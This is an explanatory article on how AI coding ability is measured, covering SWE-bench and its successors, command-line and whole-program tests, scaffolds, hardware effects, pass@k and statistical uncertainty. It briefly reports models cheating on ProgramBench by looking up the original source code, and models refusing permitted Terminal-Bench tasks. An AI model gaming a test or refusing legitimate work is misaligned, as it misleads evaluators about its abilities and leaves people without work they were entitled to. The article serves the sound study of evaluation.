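# Evaluating AI coding ability, and how coding tests are used alongside broad benchmarks

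## What coding evaluations and broad benchmarks are

A coding evaluation is a test in which an AI system writes, repairs or changes software. Most coding evaluations are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, so people can compare different systems on the same work. The usual score is the pass rate, the share of tasks on which the submitted code passes every automated check. Broad benchmarks also use fixed tasks and a scoring rule, but their tasks come from many subjects, such as law and physics. A composite index is a single number computed from scores on many benchmarks.

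People use coding scores to judge which system codes better, how a model's coding compares with its other abilities, and how much software work AI can do. A pass rate is most useful for the first of these because it ranks systems on identical tasks. Comparing a model's coding with its other abilities requires a shared scale, since a pass rate has no unit in common with a score in chess or chemistry. A pass rate also counts tasks rather than hours or jobs, so a claim about software work needs separate evidence of how closely the tasks resemble programmers' daily work.

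### One SWE-bench task from start to finish

Much of the discussion of coding ability since 2023 has focused on the SWE-bench family of benchmarks. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) drew its tasks from ordinary records on GitHub, the website where programmers store and discuss code. A project's files are stored in a repository. Users report bugs or ask for features by opening an issue. To change the code, a programmer submits a pull request, which the project's maintainers merge if they accept it.

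One task comes from SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics, and appears as a model example in OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024). A user had opened an issue reporting that the function `kernS` crashed on the expression `(2*x)/(x-1)`. The issue gives three lines of code that reproduce the crash, along with an error message showing that the function used a variable named `kern` before giving it a value. A programmer fixed the bug in a pull request, and the maintainers merged it. To turn this into a test, the benchmark's builders restored the repository to its state just before the merge.

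The system under test gets that old copy of the repository and the text of the issue. It does not get the human fix, which the builders keep as the reference solution (also called the gold patch), and it does not see the tests. It has to locate the fault and edit the files. When it has finished, the evaluation software applies the edit and runs two groups of hidden tests:

- **Fail-to-pass tests** come with the original pull request. They failed on the old code and passed once the human fix was in. In the SymPy task, the added line calls `kernS` on the expression from the issue and checks that the answer equals `2*x/(x-1)`.
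- **Pass-to-pass tests**, or regression tests, passed before the human fix and still passed after it. They catch an edit that cures the bug and breaks something else.

The system resolves the task only if every test in both groups passes. There are no part marks.

The SymPy bug is easy to describe, but the codebase to search is large. In the original benchmark, Jimenez and colleagues counted an average of 3,010 files and 438,000 lines of code per repository, excluding tests. The issue text averaged 195 words. The reference solution changed about 33 lines on average, usually in one or two files, and about 120 tests checked the result. These tests can catch a fix that is only partly right. For example, one task in their experiments was to fix Sphinx, a documentation generator that misformatted one kind of heading when a certain setting was on. A model that the researchers had trained for the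 benchmark edited the correct function, but wrote the edit as if the setting were always on. The edit failed a hidden test that ran the program with the setting off.

In those first experiments, the model could not explore the codebase itself. A text-search program picked out some files, and the model wrote its edit in one go from those. In almost half the tasks, with a moderate limit on the amount of text, the search missed every file that the reference solution changed. Evaluators now usually test an agent, which is a model that works in steps with tools, such as a command line, until it finishes or stops. The software that gives the model its tools and manages its steps is called the scaffold, or harness. The AI developer Anthropic points out in *Demystifying evals for AI agents* that evaluating an agent means evaluating the model and the scaffold together. The scaffold can make a very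 large difference. OpenAI noted that on SWE-bench Lite, an easier subset of 300 tasks, GPT-4 resolved 2.7% with an early scaffold that only retrieved files and 28.3% with a later one named CodeR.

### From HumanEval to SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench was a reaction to an older format. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) graded Codex, a GPT model that OpenAI had trained further on public code, by running its code and checking what it did. Researchers at the time mostly compared the text of generated code with a reference answer, often using BLEU, a measure of overlapping wording. That works badly for programs because two functions can share hardly any text and do the same thing, while a single wrong character can break a function that otherwise matches the reference. When Chen and colleagues calculated BLEU scores for Codex's answers, the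 scores of right and wrong answers overlapped heavily.

Their benchmark, HumanEval, has 164 problems. Each gives the opening line of a Python function and a short description of what it should do, and an average of 7.7 tests check the answer. One problem asks for the sum of the odd numbers in even positions in a list, and Codex got it right on about 17% of its attempts. Overall, Codex solved 28.8% of the problems on the first try, while GPT-3, the general model that preceded it, solved none. Codex's score rose to 70.2% when it had 100 tries per problem and got credit if any of them worked, so a pass rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many attempts it allows.

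The researchers wrote all 164 problems by hand because Codex had been trained on a large part of GitHub, which already held solutions to many published programming exercises. This reduced the risk of contamination, the presence of test tasks or their solutions in a model's training data. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) compares contamination to giving students an exam's questions and answers beforehand. These students may not memorise everything, but they will do better than students who never saw them.

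By 2023, critics complained that HumanEval's problems were too limited. Each problem stood alone and took a few lines to solve, whereas a working programmer may have to trace a fault through several files that somebody else wrote. Jimenez and colleagues also worried more broadly about saturation, which occurs when scores are so close to the maximum that a benchmark no longer separates systems. They wanted much harder tasks that a machine could still grade.

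SWE-bench takes both its problems and its tests from open-source projects. The researchers collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python repositories and kept those that maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue and that also changed the project's tests. Then they ran the tests with and without each fix, and dropped any case in which no test went from failing to passing or the software would not install or run. That left 2,294 tasks. The best model they tried, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of them. Anyone can repeat the method on newer issues, written after a model's training ended, to avoid contamination.

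A pipeline of this kind can confirm that the human fix passes the tests, but not that someone who has read only the issue could know what the tests require. In 2024, OpenAI wanted to use SWE-bench to track how well its models could work without supervision, and found that some tasks were nearly impossible. In one, from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, a user reports that a function ignores its `copy` setting and asks whether they have missed something. The hidden test requires the function to warn that the setting is going away, in the exact words the maintainers chose in a later discussion that the agent never sees. Other tasks had issue descriptions too vague to act on, and some testing environments were so hard to set up that correct code failed.

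OpenAI and the benchmark's original creators released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 to try to remove such tasks through human review. OpenAI hired 93 software developers with Python experience to review 1,699 of the tasks. Three developers separately rated each task from 0 to 3 on how underspecified the issue was and how likely the tests were to reject valid solutions. The most severe rating counted, so a 2 or 3 from one reviewer was enough to remove a task. Reviewers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague descriptions and 61.1% for unfair tests. In all, the review removed 68.3%, and the final benchmark uses 500 of the rest. The release also included a new evaluation harness that runs each task in its own container, an isolated software environment, to make the setup more reliable.

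GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, resolved 33.2% of the tasks in the new set with the best open-source scaffold, compared with 16% in the original. The new set has a larger share of short tasks, which may explain part of the increase. But when OpenAI grouped the tasks by estimated difficulty, it found that scores had also risen within the groups, as one would expect if many of the discarded tasks had been impossible rather than hard.

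Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, observe that selecting for clear issues and unambiguous solutions gives a tidier sample than most engineers meet at work. The reviewers had estimated that an experienced engineer would need less than 15 minutes for 39% of the 500 tasks and between 15 minutes and an hour for another 52%. They put only three tasks at more than four hours. One of the smallest tasks is to fix a bug in Django, a framework for building websites, whose username check accepted names with a line break at the end. The reference solution replaces one character with two in each of two lines.

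SWE-bench Verified became a standard figure in announcements of new models. According to Anthropic, scores on it rose from 40% to over 80% in about a year. OpenAI stopped reporting it in February 2026 because of faulty tests and contamination, and recommended a successor, *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) from the data company Scale AI, which has longer tasks and more varied code.

### Broad benchmarks and composite indices

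All of these tests examine one kind of work in depth, while a broad benchmark covers many subjects in less depth. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions from dozens of academic and professional subjects, and Humanity's Last Exam collects expert questions that its makers chose because AI systems did poorly on them. Neither tests whether a model can edit a large body of code and leave it working. Broad benchmarks also become saturated, even when they are difficult. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, records a gain of 30 percentage points on Humanity's Last Exam in a single year.

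Jimenez and colleagues criticized what they called "potpourri" benchmarks. They argued that each task in such a mixture tends to exercise only one or two skills, so it is usually too simple, and that the total score gives little idea of what a model can do or how to improve it. This criticism is fair if the aim is to build a better coding model, but it is weaker if the aim is to learn whether a model is capable in general, because a test built from 12 Python repositories doesn't measure knowledge of law or chemistry.

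A composite index tries to achieve breadth by combining existing tests. The most relevant one here is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI. As of May 2026, it drew on 59 benchmarks and covered 264 models, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. The list includes SWE-bench Verified, chess puzzles, research-level mathematics, graduate science questions and short factual questions. Epoch AI likens the index to an IQ test because it is meant to capture an underlying ability that helps with many tasks. The index can also stay useful after one benchmark saturates, because harder ones can still separate the newest models.

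A pass rate of 80% on SWE-bench Verified means that a system resolved 400 of 500 known tasks, and anyone can inspect the other 100. An ECI score, by contrast, is meaningful only in comparison with other models' scores, because Epoch AI fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI acknowledges that a model that is excellent at one thing and mediocre at the rest can get a low ECI.

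An index can also cover only software. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Benchmarks* averages three tests with equal weight, covering software engineering tasks, command-line work and technical questions about code. Epoch AI publishes a software version of its own index, here called the SWE-ECI, which rates models only on software engineering benchmarks. Those benchmarks are a subset of the ones in the general ECI, so the two scores share some data and are not independent.

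### Why code became the most measured ability

Code is unusually easy to grade. A test runs in seconds, costs little and gives the same result whoever runs it, as long as the environment is stable. Anthropic contrasts this with research reports, where experts may disagree about whether a summary is comprehensive. AI researchers also didn't have to invent the grading method. Chen and colleagues thought the most convincing reason to run tests was that human developers already judge code that way, and open-source projects had accumulated issues, fixes and tests for years before anyone thought to turn them into a benchmark.

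Companies that sell coding tools also need evaluations to tell whether the next model is better than the last. GitHub Copilot, an early commercial coding assistant, was powered by a version of Codex. Some of the interest in coding evaluations comes from safety work. OpenAI paid for the review behind SWE-bench Verified because it treated autonomous software engineering as one sign that a model might be becoming dangerous.

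Commercial value alone does not explain this pattern, though. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) gathered 43 benchmarks for AI agents, containing 72,342 tasks, and used a language model to match a sample of the tasks to US occupations. Its choices matched those of human annotators about 90% of the time. The tasks clustered heavily in computer and mathematical work, which accounts for 7.6% of US employment. Management is among the most valuable fields by total pay, and by their estimate 88% of its work is digital, yet it made up 1.4% of the benchmark examples. Legal work, at 70% digital, made up 0.3%. Wang and colleagues attribute the imbalance mainly to convenience, since benchmark builders favour work that is simple to specify and easy to check. They acknowledge that software skill could speed up other kinds of work, because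 people in many fields use programs to do their jobs.

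## Choosing tasks that isolate coding ability

A test isolates an ability if differences in that ability, and only those, change the score. No coding task fully meets this standard. To fix a bug, an agent has to read a report in English, find the right file, plan the change, use a command line and know the project's libraries. If it fails, the score doesn't show which of these went wrong.

Some of the extra abilities have little to do with software. Epoch AI gives an example from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. The agent gets the output of a Raman spectrometer, an instrument that identifies materials from scattered light. It has to fit two peaks in the spectrum of a graphene sample. The program can be short, but a good programmer who knew nothing about graphene could fit the wrong peaks.

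If a coding task also requires another ability, that ability distorts the results mainly when some systems lack enough of it and it isn't part of the work the test is meant to represent. The choice of task type therefore depends on what the evaluator wants to find out.

### Single functions and contest problems

Single-function tasks, such as those in HumanEval, come closest to isolating the writing of code. The model gets a precise description, with no codebase to search and no tools to operate. It has to interpret the description, use the language's built-in functions and write correct code. These tasks don't test work on existing code, and they are too short to challenge current models much.

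Contest problems are harder, but much of the added difficulty is mathematical. Suppose a problem gives a list of 200,000 whole numbers and asks how many pairs add up to a multiple of 7. Checking every pair takes about 20 billion additions, too many for a typical time limit. The fast solution counts how many numbers leave each remainder when divided by 7, then combines the counts. Once someone has seen this, the code takes a few lines. A high contest score shows that a model can find efficient algorithms and implement them carefully, but it is weak evidence that the model can work in a large codebase. Contamination is also a constant risk, because organisers tend to publish old problems and contestants publish their solutions.

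### Issue repair

Issue repair, the SWE-bench format, tests whether a model can find and fix a fault in someone else's code without breaking anything. Much of the work is searching and reading, so a model can fail before it writes any code. The format involves few design decisions because the project's structure already exists. The older tasks have also become too easy to rank the best models. On 1 September 2026, Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard listed Claude Opus 5 at 97.0%, with the next two models less than a percentage point behind.

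SWE-Bench Pro keeps the format but makes the tasks larger. It has 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories, of which 731 tasks from 11 repositories are public. Its reference solutions change an average of 107.4 lines across 4.1 files, compared with about 33 lines in the original SWE-bench. To make a task, Scale AI's engineers get a project running in a container, then look for two consecutive saved versions of the code where the later one fixes a bug or adds a feature, and makes a failing test pass. Human experts turn the programmers' notes into a problem statement and a list of requirements, and sometimes specify the interface the new code must provide. These details should prevent unfair hidden tests like the one in SWE-bench's scikit-learn task. They also mean the agent no longer has to work out what the user wants.

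In mid-September 2026, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 had the highest score, 61.5%, in Scale AI's table for the public tasks. Developers report scores as high as 89.9%, for Claude Opus 5.5, from their own runs, which may use a different setup. OpenAI had recommended the benchmark but withdrew the recommendation after auditing Scale AI's public tasks.

An average over so few repositories depends heavily on which ones the builders picked. In Scale AI's first published results, every model passed fewer than 10% of the tasks on some repositories, while certain models passed more than half on others.

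### Features built from a short brief

In a feature task, the agent adds something new to an existing project. If the brief is short, the agent also has to settle the details it leaves open. DeepSWE, from the data company Datacurve, has 113 feature tasks across 91 open-source repositories and five languages. One task is to extend ABS, a small programming language, so that its arrays and strings accept a third slice component, as in `value[start:end:step]`. The agent has to find the code that handles slices, extend it and consider edge cases such as a step of zero. According to *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, DeepSWE's solutions need around 5.5 times as many lines of code as those in SWE-Bench Pro.

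A short brief allows many correct solutions, so the grading has to accept all of them. Epoch AI notes that each DeepSWE task has a hand-written program that tests what the software does rather than how the agent built it. DeepSWE's authors wrote the tasks from scratch and never submitted the solutions to the projects, so there is no merged fix for a model to have memorized.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reported DeepSWE version 1.1 scores of 74.1% for that model, 73.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 73.7% for Claude Opus 5. Each of the 113 tasks is worth 0.9 points, so the three models are effectively tied. A weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored zero on DeepSWE despite scoring 39% on SWE-Bench Pro, VentureBeat reported in May 2026. VentureBeat suggested that easier and possibly contaminated tests had inflated some mid-tier models' scores. That may be right, but DeepSWE's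 tasks are also longer and their instructions shorter, and either difference could cause a small model to fail.

Stanford AIMS Lab's *DeepSWE* page gives some idea of how far the benchmark measures a single ability. It applies a Rasch model, a standard tool in educational testing, to 36,289 pass-or-fail results from 68 systems. The model gives the chance of a pass as p = σ(θ − z + c), where θ is the system's ability, z is the task's difficulty, c adjusts for the condition of the run, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. On held-out results, the model gave a random pass a higher probability than a random failure about 84.5% of the time, so one ability score per system predicts a good deal. But that score may not isolate coding ability. If the systems that write better code also search and plan better, θ will reflect all three skills.

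Benchmark designers also have to decide whether to score how well code is designed or only whether it works. Snorkel AI (2026) scored the same models both ways. GPT-5.5 led Claude Fable 5 by 56.8% to 46.5% when solutions only had to work, but Fable 5 led by 29.1% to 15.9% when they also had to meet standards of taste and design. FrontierCode, another recent benchmark, also rewards code that is clean enough to merge.

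### Command-line work

Command-line tasks give the agent a terminal and a goal, and let it choose the steps. They test skills that issue repair tests only slightly, such as installing software, inspecting running processes and configuring a machine. They also require a lot of specialist knowledge. In a Terminal-Bench task that Vals AI reproduces, the agent must train a text classifier on Yelp reviews. The classifier must be under 150 MB and reach an accuracy of at least 0.62 on reviews that the agent can't see. Knowing how to shrink such a classifier probably matters more than programming skill. Command-line tasks usually don't test whether the agent can maintain a large codebase over the long term or write code that another programmer could read.

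Terminal-Bench 3.0 is deliberately broad. Its 74 tasks cover coding and non-coding work in seven domains, and the files agents submit include music scores, mechanical designs and formal proofs. Agents may use the internet but are told not to look for solutions to the specific task. Internet access reduces the need to remember library details but makes web search skill part of the test. At launch, GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest score, 34.4%.

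Version 4.0 of Terminal-Bench removed eight tasks, two because every model in the latest generation solved them on all five attempts and two because models refused to do them. It also fixed 19 others and raised the time limits to a flat eight hours, which leading models now rarely reach. Tight limits partly reward speed, so this change makes the score a better measure of ability. Refusals still account for many of the remaining errors, and they count against a model even if it could have done the work.

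As of early December 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked Kimi K3.1 Pro first on version 4.0 with 67.2%, ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon with 65.2% and GPT-6.2 Astra with 64.1%. These scores can't be compared with those on version 3.0. Claude Fable 5 scored 33.8% at the launch of 3.0 and 44.5% on 4.0 in OpenAI's table, although the model had not changed.

Two coding tests can lead to very different conclusions about the same model. In the same table, Gemini 3.8 Flash nearly matched GPT-6 Astra on DeepSWE but scored 19.1% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, against Astra's 57.9%.

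### Whole programs

*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) aims to test the decisions that shape a project, which repairing or extending one hardly tests, by having agents rebuild existing programs. In each of its 200 tasks, the agent gets a working program and its user documentation, but no source code. It can run the program as often as it likes to see what it does, then writes its own version in any language and with any structure. The originals range from small command-line tools to the SQLite database and the FFmpeg video software, with a median of 8,635 lines of code.

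The grading compares only behaviour. Another agent wrote the hidden tests by running each original program on many inputs and recording the output, which gave a median of 770 tests per task. In May 2026, none of the nine models tested passed every test for any program. Claude Opus 4.7 came closest, passing at least 95% of the tests on 3% of the tasks. Developers have released several stronger models since then.

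A ProgramBench score also depends on how well a model investigates an unfamiliar program and how long it keeps going. GPT 5.4 used a median of 17 commands per task and Claude Sonnet 4.6 used 868, although both could take up to 1,000 steps. In 98.1% of runs, the model submitted its work before reaching a limit, so part of the difference between models is when they stop.

Memory is harder to rule out, since the original programs are open source. Yang and colleagues made models use a different programming language from the original, which should make memorised code less useful. Scores fell for the two Claude Opus models but rose for all three GPT models, so the experiment didn't settle how much memory contributes. When the researchers allowed internet access, a panel of language-model judges flagged 36% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's runs for cheating, mostly for looking up the source code, so the standard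 test runs offline.

The benchmark gives no credit for maintainable code. Solutions that passed at least 75% of the tests had a median of 1,173 lines and three files, compared with 3,068 lines and 15 files for the originals. A program could also pass while running far more slowly than the original.

### Refactoring

Refactoring means reorganising code without changing what it does. *SWE Atlas*, a suite of coding tests from Scale AI's Scale Labs, includes 70 refactoring tasks from 10 repositories. The most common kind is breaking up code that has grown too large. Others include moving duplicated code into one shared place and updating every part of a project that uses an old interface. In one task, the agent must move the code that deletes a customer's web domain from a page controller into its own function.

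Ordinary tests can check that deletion still works, but not whether the agent tidied up properly. A language model therefore also grades the change against criteria that experts wrote for the task, such as whether the agent removed four imports the controller no longer needs. In a comparison using one common scaffold, between 65% and 75% of each model's solutions passed the tests. The share that met all the required criteria varied much more, from below 35% for weaker models to 55% for stronger ones. Most of the difference between models therefore comes from thoroughness, as judged by a language model. Claude Fable 5 has the highest overall score, 54.8%.

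Refactoring depends heavily on reading code. An agent that misses a place where the old code is used will leave the job incomplete, and models that searched and read more tended to score higher. Scale Labs also has a separate test in which agents answer questions about a codebase, which evaluators can use to check whether a model that refactors badly also has trouble understanding code. Refactoring doesn't test whether a model can create new behaviour, since any change in what the program does counts as a mistake.

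### Four choices that change what a test measures

Tasks of the same type can measure different things, depending on where the code comes from and how much the agent is told. A model is unlikely to have seen private code in training. When Scale AI launched SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5 scored 23.1% on public code and 14.9% on code from 18 startups' private repositories. In September 2026, Muse Spark 1.1 had a similar gap, with 61.5% on public code and 51.5% on private code. Scale AI regards the private result as more realistic. But the startups' projects may be harder, so the gap doesn't show how much memorization raises the public scores. Outsiders also can't inspect private tasks for mistakes.

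Detailed instructions suit a test of whether a model can carry out a known plan, while brief ones suit a test of how it handles everyday requests, where part of the skill is guessing sensibly what the person wants. A brief request is fair only if every reasonable reading of it can pass, which makes the checks harder to write.

Using one programming language keeps a test simple but ties the result to that language. SWE-bench Verified is all Python, while the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* lists Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript for that benchmark's public set. In Scale AI's first results, models generally did better on Go and Python, and their scores on JavaScript and TypeScript ranged from almost zero to over 30%. An overall average therefore depends on the mix of languages. Splitting a test among many languages can leave too few tasks in each for a stable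 score. SWE-bench Multilingual has 300 tasks in nine languages, but only 12 are in C++, so a single task changes the C++ score by more than eight percentage points.

Designers also choose between mining tasks from a project's history and writing new ones. Mining takes less work and yields tasks that somebody needed done, but the answers are often public. It also tends to produce many tasks from few projects, with 50 or more per repository in SWE-Bench Pro. DeepSWE's median is one task per repository, according to a talk at the AI Engineer World's Fair in 2026, so familiarity with any single project has little effect on a model's score. Newly written tasks reflect their writers' ideas of which features are worth building.

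### A worked example

Suppose a company runs a booking system in Python and wants to know which of two models changes its code more reliably once the requirements are clear. Its engineers write 30 tasks, each of which would take an experienced engineer one to two hours. The evaluation group METR uses its task suite to study how success changes with task length, but the company isn't studying that, so its engineers keep the tasks within this narrow range.

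One task is to change the refund rule so that customers who cancel at least 48 hours ahead get a full refund and those who cancel later get half, rounded down to the cent. The instructions name the file and function to change. The hidden tests cancel bookings 49, 48 and 47 hours ahead, and include a late cancellation of a $25.01 booking, which should return $12.50.

| Choice | Removes | Admits |
|---|---|---|
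| Changes to existing code | Designing a whole program | Reading other people's code |
| The company's private code | Memory of a public project | Adapting to in-house habits |
| New tasks, graded on behaviour | Memory of an old fix; matching one author's method | Spotting the edge cases that the tests cover |
| Full requirements and file names | Guessing what the user wants; searching | Following detailed instructions |
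| Python only | Breadth across languages | Knowledge of Python |
| No internet, library manuals supplied | Web search; most recall of library details | Reading manuals |
| One simple scaffold, ample time | Advantages from special tools; most of the effect of speed | Command-line skill; persistence |

The engineers then make a second version of each task, removing only the file and function names. Any drop in the pass rate beyond chance should come from having to find the code. If they also shortened the requirements, they couldn't tell whether a drop came from searching for the code or from guessing the missing requirements.

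Suppose model A passes 26 of the 30 tasks with the names and 17 without them, while model B passes 25 and 24. The models are about equal on the company's original question, because a one-task gap could easily be luck. But model A struggles to find the code without the names. This matters little if engineers will always point the model to the right file. If they plan to hand over customers' bug reports as they arrive, model B is the better choice.

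## Running the test and stating its uncertainty

A coding score measures a model working with a particular scaffold and budget. The budget covers the number of attempts, the time and text allowed for each, and the computing power available to the agent's programs. Changing the scaffold or the budget can change the score even if the model stays the same, so Epoch AI's *Terminal-Bench* page reports results for model-scaffold pairs.

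The scaffold alone can nearly halve a model's score. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested three open models on SWE-bench Verified with two scaffolds. Mistral's Devstral-2 resolved 63.5% of the tasks with the researchers' own minimal scaffold and 34.9% with R2E-Gym, which has more features.

### A uniform setup and the developers' own

One way to compare models fairly is to run them all in the same setup. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) does this for the public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro. It uses the Terminus-2 scaffold, which gives the agent only a command line. Each task runs in its own container with 8 CPUs and 16 GB of memory, and the agent has 100 minutes to finish.

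CAIS also compared its results with the developers' own figures. It ran OpenAI's models a second time with Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line scaffold, which is separate from the 2021 Codex model. All the GPT-5.4 models used the "xhigh" reasoning setting.

| Model | CAIS, Terminus-2 | CAIS, Codex CLI | Developer's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 54.7% | 57.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3% | 50.7% | 54.4% |
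| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4% | 52.1% | 52.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51.4% | – | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.7% | – | 53.4% |

GPT-5.4 leads Claude Opus 4.6 by 4.3 points in the developers' figures, but Opus 4.6 leads by 6.2 points in the uniform setup. The developers don't seem to have inflated their numbers much. When CAIS used Codex CLI, it came within four points of all three of OpenAI's figures, and it scored Opus 4.6 higher than Anthropic did. Most of the difference between the two sets of scores for the OpenAI models comes from the scaffold.

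Using the same scaffold for every model can still favor some models over others. A uniform scaffold is the right choice for comparing how models perform with only a command line. Someone choosing between finished products should test each model with the scaffold its developer sells. If the two tests rank the models differently, the evaluator should report both results.

The ranking on Terminal-Bench 2.1 also depends on whose figures are used. In a chart from R&D World's *Agentic coding benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.5 leads Claude Mythos 5 by 88.0% to 84.3% on OpenAI's figures. Anthropic's figure for Mythos 5, from a different scaffold, is also 88.0%, which would make the two models tie.

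### Effort, limits and hardware

Many models let the user choose how much they reason before acting. More reasoning usually costs more and often raises the score, so a report should name the setting. Some products also split a job among several agents. According to R&D World's chart, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 91.9% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 with several agents and 88.8% without them. Comparing the first figure with a rival's single-agent score would partly measure the difference in their budgets.

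Evaluators who can set the temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of words is, should report it too. Bjarnason and colleagues found that DeepSWE-preview, a model unrelated to the DeepSWE benchmark, resolved 31.4% of tasks with their own scaffold at a temperature of 1 and 20.4% at 0. Devstral-2 scored about the same at both temperatures they tried.

A run can end before the agent has finished if it hits a limit on time or on tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Claude Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens and sometimes exceeded its output limit, while Claude Opus 5 used 6.5 billion. Terminal-Bench's maintainers say that a setting that allows longer outputs, which they had not turned on, might have helped. An evaluator should count how many runs hit a limit. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a similar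 check on token budgets.

Hardware affects scores because the agent runs real programs. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports results for the same Claude model and scaffold on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with six levels of computing resources. At the strictest level, each container got exactly the recommended resources, and the system shut it down if it went over, even for a moment. The score was 6 points higher with no cap than at the strictest level.

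Up to about three times the recommended amount, the extra resources mainly prevented crashes. Infrastructure failures fell from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the score hardly changed, because most of the agents that had crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, the score rose faster than the crashes fell, so the resources were helping agents solve tasks.

One task, fitting a statistical model called a Bayesian network, shows how this happens. Some models start by installing many data science libraries. If the container has little memory, it shuts down during the installation, before the agent has written any of its solution. Other models write the mathematics themselves using Python's standard library, and succeed. A tight memory limit favours the second approach, so the hardware can affect the models' ranking as well as their scores.

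The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points. Anthropic recommends specifying the resources each container is guaranteed and a higher limit at which the system shuts it down. It also recommends choosing the gap between them so that scores at the two levels differ only by chance. Terminal-Bench's maintainers require new runs when they change the resources, but they can regrade the saved work if they change only the grading.

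### What repeated attempts measure

An agent can pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. The standard way to score repeated attempts is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Suppose an evaluator runs a task n times and c of the runs pass. Chen and colleagues estimate pass@k as:

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The denominator is the number of ways to pick k of the n runs, and the numerator is the number of those picks that contain only failures. Subtracting the fraction from 1 gives the share of picks with at least one success. For a whole benchmark, the evaluator averages this share over the tasks.

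Take a task with 10 runs, of which 3 succeed:

- **pass@1** is 1 − 7/10, or 30%.
- **pass@5** is 1 − C(7, 5)/C(10, 5) = 1 − 21/252, or about 92%.

The chance that two runs drawn from the ten both succeed is much lower, about 7%, because only 3 of the 45 possible pairs contain two successes. Bjarnason and colleagues use pass^k for the chance that all k attempts succeed, and compute it as C(c, k)/C(n, k). A report could therefore give 92%, 30% or 7% as the headline figure for the same ten runs.

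Chen and colleagues show that a simpler calculation, 1 − 0.7⁵ = 83% for a 30% success rate, gives results that are too low on average when the success rate is estimated from a limited number of runs. Their formula is right on average, but it can still be far off for a single task. If only 2 of the 10 runs had passed, it would have given 78% rather than 92%. They used 200 samples per problem to get stable estimates.

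The formula also assumes that the attempts are independent, so it doesn't apply if the agent can see its earlier failures. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) warns against treating the test cases for one submission as separate attempts. A program that passes 3 of its 10 tests counts as one failed attempt, and its results don't show how a second attempt would do.

The right measure depends on how people will use the agent. Pass@k suits work where something can reliably pick out a correct answer, such as a complete set of tests. Without such a check, much of the benefit of generating several answers disappears. A later version of the 2021 Codex model solved 77.5% of HumanEval problems when the hidden tests were used to choose the best of 100 samples, but 44.5% when Chen and colleagues chose the sample to which the model had assigned the highest average probability. Pass^k is more useful when an agent will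 do similar jobs repeatedly without anyone checking its work. On SWE-bench Verified, Devstral-2 scored 63.5% on pass@1, 76.2% on pass@5 and 49.1% on pass^5.

### When a lead means nothing

Even a carefully run test has a limited number of tasks, so another set of similar tasks would give a somewhat different score. If the tasks are a random sample from a larger pool, the standard error of a pass rate p on N tasks is √(p(1−p)/N). Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives the usual 95% margin of error.

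For a score of 80% on 500 tasks, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/500), or 1.8 points, so the 95% margin of error is about 3.5 points either way. For 60% on 113 tasks, the size of DeepSWE, it is about 9 points. Halving the margin takes four times as many tasks. The true margins are probably wider for benchmarks that draw many tasks from a few repositories, because results on tasks from the same project tend to be correlated.

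Scores also vary when the tasks stay the same. Bjarnason and colleagues ran their models ten times on each of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, at two temperatures and with two scaffolds, totaling 60,000 runs. The gap between the best and worst of ten identical evaluations ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points. Setting the temperature to zero, which should in theory make a model give the same output each time, didn't remove the variation, partly because of tiny rounding differences in the hardware's calculations.

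Small differences between runs can grow as an agent works. In one Django task, two runs at temperature zero began with the same 93 tokens. Then one set out to "search for" a class and the other to "check" the source code. The first run searched a single file and later put its new code in the wrong place. The second run searched a whole directory and solved the task.

Repeating the evaluation averages out this kind of variation. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, with the typical variation they observed, detecting a 5-point improvement takes 2 full runs of each system, a 2-point improvement takes 9 and a 1-point improvement takes 36. But repetition can't make up for having too few tasks. Devstral-2's score of 63.5% has a margin of error of about 4.2 points with a single run. Averaging ten runs would reduce it only to about 3.7, because most of the uncertainty comes from which 500 tasks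 are in the benchmark.

The difference between two models' scores has a wider margin of error than either score, because both are uncertain. If two models score around 80% on 500 tasks and only their totals are available, a lead of less than about 5 points could easily be chance. For scores around 60% on 113 tasks, the threshold is about 13 points.

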